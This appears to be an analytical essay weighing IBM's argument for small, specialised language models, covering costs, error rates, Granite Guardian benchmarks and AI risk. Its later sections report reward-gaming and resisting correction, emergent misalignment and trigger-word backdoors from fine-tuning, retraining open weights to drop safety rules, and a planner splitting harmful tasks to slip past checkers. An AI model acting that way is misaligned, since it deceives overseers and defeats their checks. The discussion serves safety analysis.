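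The paper's best-known numbers are estimates. The researchers looked at what three open-source agents use their models for and judged that small models could reliably take over about 60 percent of the calls in MetaGPT, 40 percent in Open Operator and 70 percent in Cradle. They did not test this by replacing any calls. Several of the small models they praise had beaten GPT-4o or Claude 3.5, which were already ageing when the paper appeared.

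*AgentFloor* (2026) provides some of the missing measurements. On 30 tasks that required software tools, Google's open 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model and OpenAI's GPT-5 both succeeded about 60 percent of the time. Per success, Gemma cost about a fifteenth as much as GPT-5 on a Mac and a third as much on a rented cloud processor. The calculation counts only the roughly 16 seconds of machine time used per success, so the saving on the rented processor disappears if it is idle two-thirds of the time, as the Nvidia researchers feared. IBM's three-billion-parameter Granite 4 was 71 times cheaper than GPT-5 per success but succeeded only 40 percent of the time.

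*AgentFloor* compares GPT-5, which is more than a year old, with small models that nobody had tuned, so it is unfair to both sides. Testing a small model tuned on a company's own records against a current frontier model on that company's work would settle most of the argument, but few such results are public. For now, the measured savings at equal quality are real but well short of fiftyfold.

### What two more errors in a hundred cost

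A small model that costs one-fiftieth as much may not be worth using if it makes more errors. Suppose a task costs $0.50 on the large model and $0.01 on the small one, and the small one makes two more errors per 100 tasks. Over 1,000 tasks, the small model saves $490 but makes 20 extra errors, so it saves money overall only if each extra error costs less than $24.50.

Many errors cost less than that. *Bigger AI models aren't always better* (Mills, 2026) gives an example from the analytics company Conviva, in which some customers of an online shop agreed to a 20 percent refund but received 25 percent. That mistake costs $5 on a $100 order, so the small model is clearly the better choice. At Notre Dame, though, Raghavan also described a chatbot that answers employees' questions about their benefits, about which he said, "I cannot go wrong". An employee who misses a health insurance deadline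 because of a wrong answer could lose thousands of dollars. By his own account, then, an enterprise will not always choose the cheaper model.

The break-even point depends on the saving in dollars, which may be tiny even when one model is many times cheaper than another. *From Small to Large* (2026) compares models on medical exam questions. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 86.8 percent, 1.5 points below the best model, and cost about $0.27 per 1,000 questions, a seventh of the best model's price. The best model cost about $1.62 more per 1,000 questions and made 15 fewer mistakes, so it was the better buy if a mistake cost more than 11 cents.

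Errors also accumulate when an agent works through several steps, so a small difference in accuracy per step becomes a much larger difference in completed jobs. If the steps are independent and nothing checks them, a model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes about 90 percent of ten-step jobs (0.99^10). At 97 percent per step, it completes about 74 percent.

If the $0.50 and $0.01 are prices per step, the savings grow along with the failures, and the break-even point is about $29 per failed job. If they are prices for the whole job, the break-even point is about $3. Checks between steps help a lot, so the quality of IBM's checkers matters more to Raghavan's case than that of any one small model.

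The largest models need checking too. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right across repeated tries and all four variants. On this stricter measure, 12 frontier and cheaper "fast" models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored between 18.6 and 92.4 percent.

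Kelly and colleagues looked for questions that models get wrong, and visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, so a model that only sorts invoices by their text should do better. But a buyer who compares two models by their single-try scores, the basis of Raghavan's 0.02 figure, can easily miss the difference that matters in daily use.

### Who gains if he is right

According to NDTV's *Is India Behind US, China In AI?*, IBM's chief executive, Krishna, said at Davos that trillion-parameter models would become commodities with "no switching cost" and that their price would fall to a bare minimum. He recommended models of about 50 billion parameters, which he called 100 times cheaper to run. His Fortune essay *IBM CEO* (2025) had put the savings from fit-for-purpose models at up to 30-fold. ITPro quotes him calling large models "very useful". In that sense, he treats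 small models as an addition to large ones, which is close to Raghavan's position.

His prediction about prices would weaken the case for small models. If competition cut the price of the large model in the earlier example from $0.50 to $0.05, the small one would save $40 per 1,000 tasks, and its extra errors would outweigh that saving if each cost more than $2. "No switching cost" is also hard to reconcile with Raghavan's complaint that developers struggle to move their long prompts between models.

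Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026, already above the $90 billion that expert forecasters had expected by the end of the year. Demand for the frontier developers' products is still enormous, but this does not rule out Krishna's forecast, since companies can also make a lot of money selling a commodity such as oil.

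If Raghavan is right, the companies that use AI gain most, because they pay less for routine work. Firms that connect and manage the models, including IBM, also gain, as do companies that sell specialised models. One of these is Calix, a broadband technology company whose product chief made much the same case to Mills. Nvidia has less at stake than the title of its researchers' paper suggests, because it sells processors for models of every size.

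Frontier developers would probably handle fewer calls but keep the planning work. By one estimate, small models could handle 60 of every 100 calls in MetaGPT. If each of those calls cost a thirtieth as much as before and the other 40 cost the same, the customer's bill would fall from 100 units to 42. The frontier supplier would still receive 40 of those units. It would lose 60 percent of its income from that customer but collect about 95 percent of what the customer spends on models. It could recover the lost income if cheaper agents led companies to run two or three times as many.

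*Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) gives the large model a smaller role, recommending small models as the default and large ones as a fallback for the hardest cases. That would cut costs further, but the system would have to recognise the hard cases, and Suvarna and colleagues found that small models are worse at predicting their own failures.

### The middle bucket in 2026

Developers are still releasing open models of 100 to 200 billion parameters, fourteen months after Raghavan predicted that such models would disappear. The Indian company Sarvam launched one with 105 billion parameters at the India AI Summit in February 2026. Outlook Business called it a frontier model, but its uncompressed size of 210 gigabytes puts it in Raghavan's middle bucket.

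In July, IBM (2026) announced a partnership with Sarvam to develop AI for Indian governments and regulated companies. The announcement mentions Sarvam's reasoning models but doesn't name the 105-billion-parameter one. Raghavan, quoted in support, spoke about giving organisations control over how they govern, deploy and operate AI. Demand for that control helps explain why the middle bucket has survived. A government that wants a capable model in its own languages, on its own machines, may find small models too weak and cannot download most frontier models.

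There is some evidence of the squeeze Raghavan expected. Gemma's tie with GPT-5 shows how much a 26-billion-parameter model can now do. IBM was planning a "Granite 4.0 Medium" in October 2025, but kept its next two generations of language models to 30 billion parameters or fewer. However, a model of Krishna's preferred size, 50 billion parameters, would take up 100 gigabytes, too much for a single 80-gigabyte H100 without compression. IBM has also been working with Google on software that makes large models cheaper for clients to run themselves, and its new partner in India has built a model of the size Raghavan expected customers to abandon. He gave no date, and a new release does not prove that many companies use it, so his forecast could still come true.

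## Where the risk lies

Governments and companies that want control over their AI are partly worried about what could go wrong with it. Raghavan discussed that worry in the first of the three parts of his Notre Dame talk, and the risks he described all arise from how a company uses AI. Other researchers think the gravest dangers come from the most capable models, whoever uses them. If they are right, a company could follow all of Raghavan's advice and still be exposed to those dangers.

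### Layers of risk

In ThinkND's transcript of the talk, Raghavan describes risk as a set of nested circles. At the centre is older machine learning, such as a bank's model for scoring loan applications. The bank has to ask whether the model treats groups of people fairly, whether someone could trick it and whether anyone can explain its decisions. Generative models add the risk of false statements and doubt about training data that the company never saw. Agents add the risk of harmful actions, since an agent may call the wrong software tool or one it has no permission to use. These risks accumulate, so a company that uses agents still has to worry about fairness.

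Some of the agent risks are mundane. An agent can overload the company's database by repeating a query too often, or send confidential data to another agent outside the company. Jailbreaks, messages written to get a model past its safety rules, also become more dangerous, because hostile text could end up as a new record in a database. Raghavan said companies were still working out whether an agent should have all the access rights of the employee it works for or only temporary ones.

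In Raghavan's best example, a customer gives an agent a house price and an interest rate, asks for the monthly mortgage payment, and then asks about the future value of another investment. His team included the second question to confuse the model, and he said that even very good models put numbers from it into the mortgage calculation.

Suppose the loan is $400,000 over 30 years at 6 percent and the investment earns 8 percent. The correct payment is about $2,398 a month. If the agent sends the calculator 8 percent instead, the answer is $2,935, which is $537 too high. The software accepts 8 because it is a valid interest rate, whereas it would have rejected a word and done no harm. A check that the rate appears in the customer's message would also let 8 through, because both rates appear there, so the check has to determine what each number refers to.

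### IBM's remedies

Raghavan said clients most often struggle to decide which risks to worry about. IBM publishes a catalogue of risks, the Risk Atlas, which grew out of its ethics board's work. A program that recommends suits needs different precautions from one that helps diagnose illness, so IBM and researchers at Notre Dame built a companion tool, Risk Atlas Nexus. A developer describes the planned application, and the tool picks out the relevant risks and precautions. IBM also sells "regulatory packs", which list the evidence a particular law requires and how often to monitor the system. The catalogue is free and, like Granite, leads customers towards a paid product.

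Granite Guardian is a family of small models that check messages while a system runs. It can check a user's message for abuse or jailbreaks before the main model receives it, then check the reply for harmful content or statements that the source documents don't support. The main model can come from any developer. IBM has also trained Guardian to detect errors like the one in the mortgage example.

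IBM's researchers have built a more thorough check for answers that have to be right, such as those about employee benefits. The check breaks an answer into separate claims, rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, and searches a trusted set of documents for evidence. It also links related claims, because if one is false, any that depend on it are probably false too.

IBM publishes a cryptographic signature with each Granite model, so customers can confirm that a downloaded file is exactly the one IBM released. Raghavan said people had compressed or otherwise changed earlier releases until they were no longer really IBM's models. Granite also has a certificate under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Auditors from Schellman spent three months examining how IBM collects and cleans its data and builds its models, and Stanford CRFM names the firm as one of the few outsiders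 with access to the training data. Customers can use these measures to learn who made a model and how carefully, but a signed model from a certified developer can still make a mistake on a mortgage.

Simplicity is the remedy closest to the rest of Raghavan's argument. He thinks companies struggle to govern AI partly because they build it in needlessly complicated ways, and that moving a rule from a long prompt into ordinary code leaves less to chance. He compared the remaining randomness to network failures, which software hides by retrying. He said the hardest part is telling developers how uncertain an answer is in a form they can use. Researchers once did excellent work on databases that store probabilities, but industry ignored it because using them required advanced knowledge of statistics.

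### How well Guardian works

The best outside evidence is *GuardBench* (2024), a test for models that detect unsafe text, by Bassani and Sanchez of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It uses F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of unsafe messages a model catches with the share of the messages it flags that are unsafe. IBM holds the top four places on the GuardBench leaderboard, which covers 15 models. The table shows part of the leaderboard.

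| Model | Parameters | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 8.2 billion | 86.4 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 2.6 billion | 84.3 |
| Nvidia Aegis Defensive | 6.7 billion | 82.2 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 3B | 3.3 billion | 81.9 |
| Meta Llama Guard 3 8B | 8.0 billion | 78.3 |
| Google ShieldGemma 9B | 9.2 billion | 70.9 |

These results are good evidence for small specialist models, since IBM's 2.6-billion-parameter model beat rivals around three times its size. The three-billion-parameter one that Raghavan singled out in his talk came sixth. According to IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, the team trained Guardian only on English, yet the best version lost just five points or so when the prompts were in German, French, Italian or Spanish. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* also found no link between a model's size and how well it detected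 unsafe content. A four-billion-parameter model did best of the 14 tested, catching 84 percent of unsafe content, while some larger ones missed up to 75 percent.

Guardian does worse on real conversations. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) gives the newer Guardian 3.3 an F1 of 87 on one English safety test but 65 on ToxicChat, a collection of messages that people sent to a public chatbot. About 7 percent of those messages are toxic. If Guardian wrongly flagged as many messages as it missed, then in 10,000 such messages it would catch 455 of the 700 toxic ones, miss the other 245 and flag 245 harmless ones.

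Granite Guardian's ability to spot unsupported statements is also limited. In *Granite Guardian* (2024), IBM reported an average score of 0.854 for an early eight-billion-parameter version, which means that, given one supported and one unsupported statement, the model rates the supported one as better grounded about 85 percent of the time. That is useful for deciding which answers a person should review, but well short of what Raghavan wants from the benefits chatbot.

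None of these results covers the mortgage problem. GuardBench tests unsafe text, and Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* says tests of such models still need to include tool calls, among other things. Raghavan said Guardian keeps getting better at catching these errors but gave no figure. IBM Research's *IBM further strengthens Granite for enterprise deployment with HackerOne* reports that only 0.03 percent of jailbreaks on a standard test succeed when Guardian protects a Granite model. An attacker who keeps inventing new jailbreaks will probably succeed more often.

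### What IBM discloses

IBM is unusually open about how it builds its models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave it 95 points out of 100, the highest score in the index's three years. The 13 companies assessed averaged about 41, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. Wan and colleagues note that companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so the ranking partly reflects how much effort companies put into reporting.

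Companies also earn points on the index for disclosing a practice, whether or not the practice is safe. IBM earned a point for explaining how it prevents theft of its models, although its explanation was that anyone can download them once they are released.

IBM discloses that its safety tests cover seven risks: explicit content, deception, discrimination, harmful information, violence, substance abuse and leaks of personal data. It holds back a model that averages below 0.8 on a test of these risks, and Granite 3.0 8B scored between 0.81 and 0.87 on each. The list has no separate entry for biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. Leaving them out was reasonable for an eight-billion-parameter model in 2024, but they are the dangers that worry people about frontier models.

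### The danger at the frontier

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026), he worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. If a weak model does this, someone will probably notice its bad work, but a model more capable than its graders might hide what it is doing and resist correction, so the danger would grow with capability.

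Fortune (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop neural networks, estimates a 10 to 20 percent chance of human extinction within three decades, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sees a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". These are personal judgements, with no record of similar events to check them against.

The evidence is firmer that frontier models can endanger people who never use them. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first, named no algorithms and kept their methods secret. They see no immediate threat to the public, but they have moved up their own switch to newer standards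 to the first half of 2027.

A bank that runs only small models on its own machines still depends on that cryptography. Filling in every questionnaire in the Risk Atlas and putting Guardian in front of every model would not protect it from a discovery in someone else's laboratory. The announcement shows that some consequences of frontier AI reach everyone, even before a model has any customers. It doesn't show that models will turn on their developers, as Christiano fears. The companies found the weaknesses, reported them and gave others time to prepare.

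Raghavan does not discuss dangers of this kind in the Notre Dame talk, and no public statement by him about them is easy to find, so his view is unknown. Remarks by his colleague Sandip Patel, who runs IBM's business in India and South Asia, should not be taken as Raghavan's view. In Rediff's *IBM India MD Sandip Patel On AI Governance, Innovation & Bharat Core* (2026), Patel said no technology should be "artificially paused" and called for vigilance instead. He also accepted that autonomous agents and people with bad intentions pose real risks.

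### Why the law counts computation

The AI Act that the European Union passed in 2024 also treats the largest models as a special danger. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer then has to test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission can change the threshold or designate a model below it as posing systemic risk.

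Granite models are far below the threshold. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so an eight-billion-parameter model that learns from 12 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 8 billion × 12 trillion, or 5.8 × 10^23, operations. IBM calculated 5.66 × 10^23 for Granite 3.0 8B from measured processor speed and running time. Both figures are roughly a seventeenth of the threshold. The whole Granite 3.0 family, including all the experiments, used about half the threshold amount. A model with 30 billion parameters, the size of the largest Granite 4.2, would have to learn from about 56 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

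The threshold is a rough guide to danger because it counts only the computation used in training. Better data and more computation per answer can make a small model more capable while leaving it far below the threshold. If small models trail the frontier by about two years on code and mathematics, as the description of Raghavan's podcast suggests, then a fixed threshold covers the first developers to reach an ability but misses those who reach it later with less training computation, though defenders will have had time to prepare by then.

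### Whether small models are safe

When a dangerous ability reaches small models with open weights, nobody can take it back. IBM cannot recall Granite from someone's laptop the way a frontier developer can withdraw a model from its paid interface. Anyone can retrain a downloaded copy to ignore its safety rules, and a signature reveals the change only to people who check it.

Companies can also damage a model by accident. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also gave harmful answers to 20 percent of a set of questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It sometimes answered that AI should enslave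 humans. The original model gave no harmful answers to these questions.

Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. Training on secure code did not cause it, nor did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. They suspect the apparent intent behind the training examples affects what the model learns. The effect was nearly absent in weaker models and reached about 50 percent in GPT-4.1, which would be good news for small models.

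Later experiments with openly bad advice are less reassuring. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three versions of a three-billion-parameter model, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. On 168 questions from other fields, the versions gave misaligned answers 27, 35 and 27 percent of the time. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and it gave misaligned answers about 45 percent of the time. Every model they tried became misaligned, including the smallest, which had one billion parameters. Both teams trained LoRA adapters, like those IBM offers for Granite.

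*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a more reassuring result with insecure code. Only two of the 12 open models became misaligned in both training runs, and each of those had more than 200 billion parameters. In most of the affected runs, stopping training early avoided the problem while keeping at least 90 percent of the skill. Betley and colleagues doubt that early stopping is enough, because in their experiments the model was still improving at its task as the misalignment developed.

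The type of training data probably explains much of the disagreement about size. A model has to recognise a security flaw before it can treat it as a sign of bad intent, whereas dangerous medical advice is plainly harmful. Larger models seem more susceptible overall, although small models are clearly susceptible too. Schreiber and Goldstein found an even stronger link with size when they used medical data.

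A company that fine-tunes on mostly sound records faces little risk. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), only one of six models with eight or nine billion parameters became significantly misaligned, at 18 percent, after training on half bad advice and half ordinary chat. The risk is greater when nearly all the examples are bad, and then few are needed. Paulo and colleagues got roughly the full effect from 5 percent of their data, or about 300 examples. An attacker who tampered with a small training set could do worse, since Betley and colleagues produced models that misbehave only when a particular word appears in the message, which ordinary testing would probably miss.

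Raghavan's approach gives a company a larger number of adapted models to test, but it limits what each one can do. In his talk, he described a function that reads a contract and can return only "yes" or "no". A misaligned model used this way could give the wrong answer but could not offer dangerous advice.

The frontier model that plans the work has no such limits, and its faults stay in the system even if it handles only a few percent of the tokens. It could also split a harmful task into steps that each look harmless to the small model that carries them out and to the Guardian model that checks them.

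Ordinary code is the best protection here, as Raghavan's emphasis on it implies. A program can block any payment above $1,000 that lacks a manager's approval, whichever model submits it. This limits the damage a planner can do inside one company, but not what the same model can do for other customers or in its developer's laboratory.
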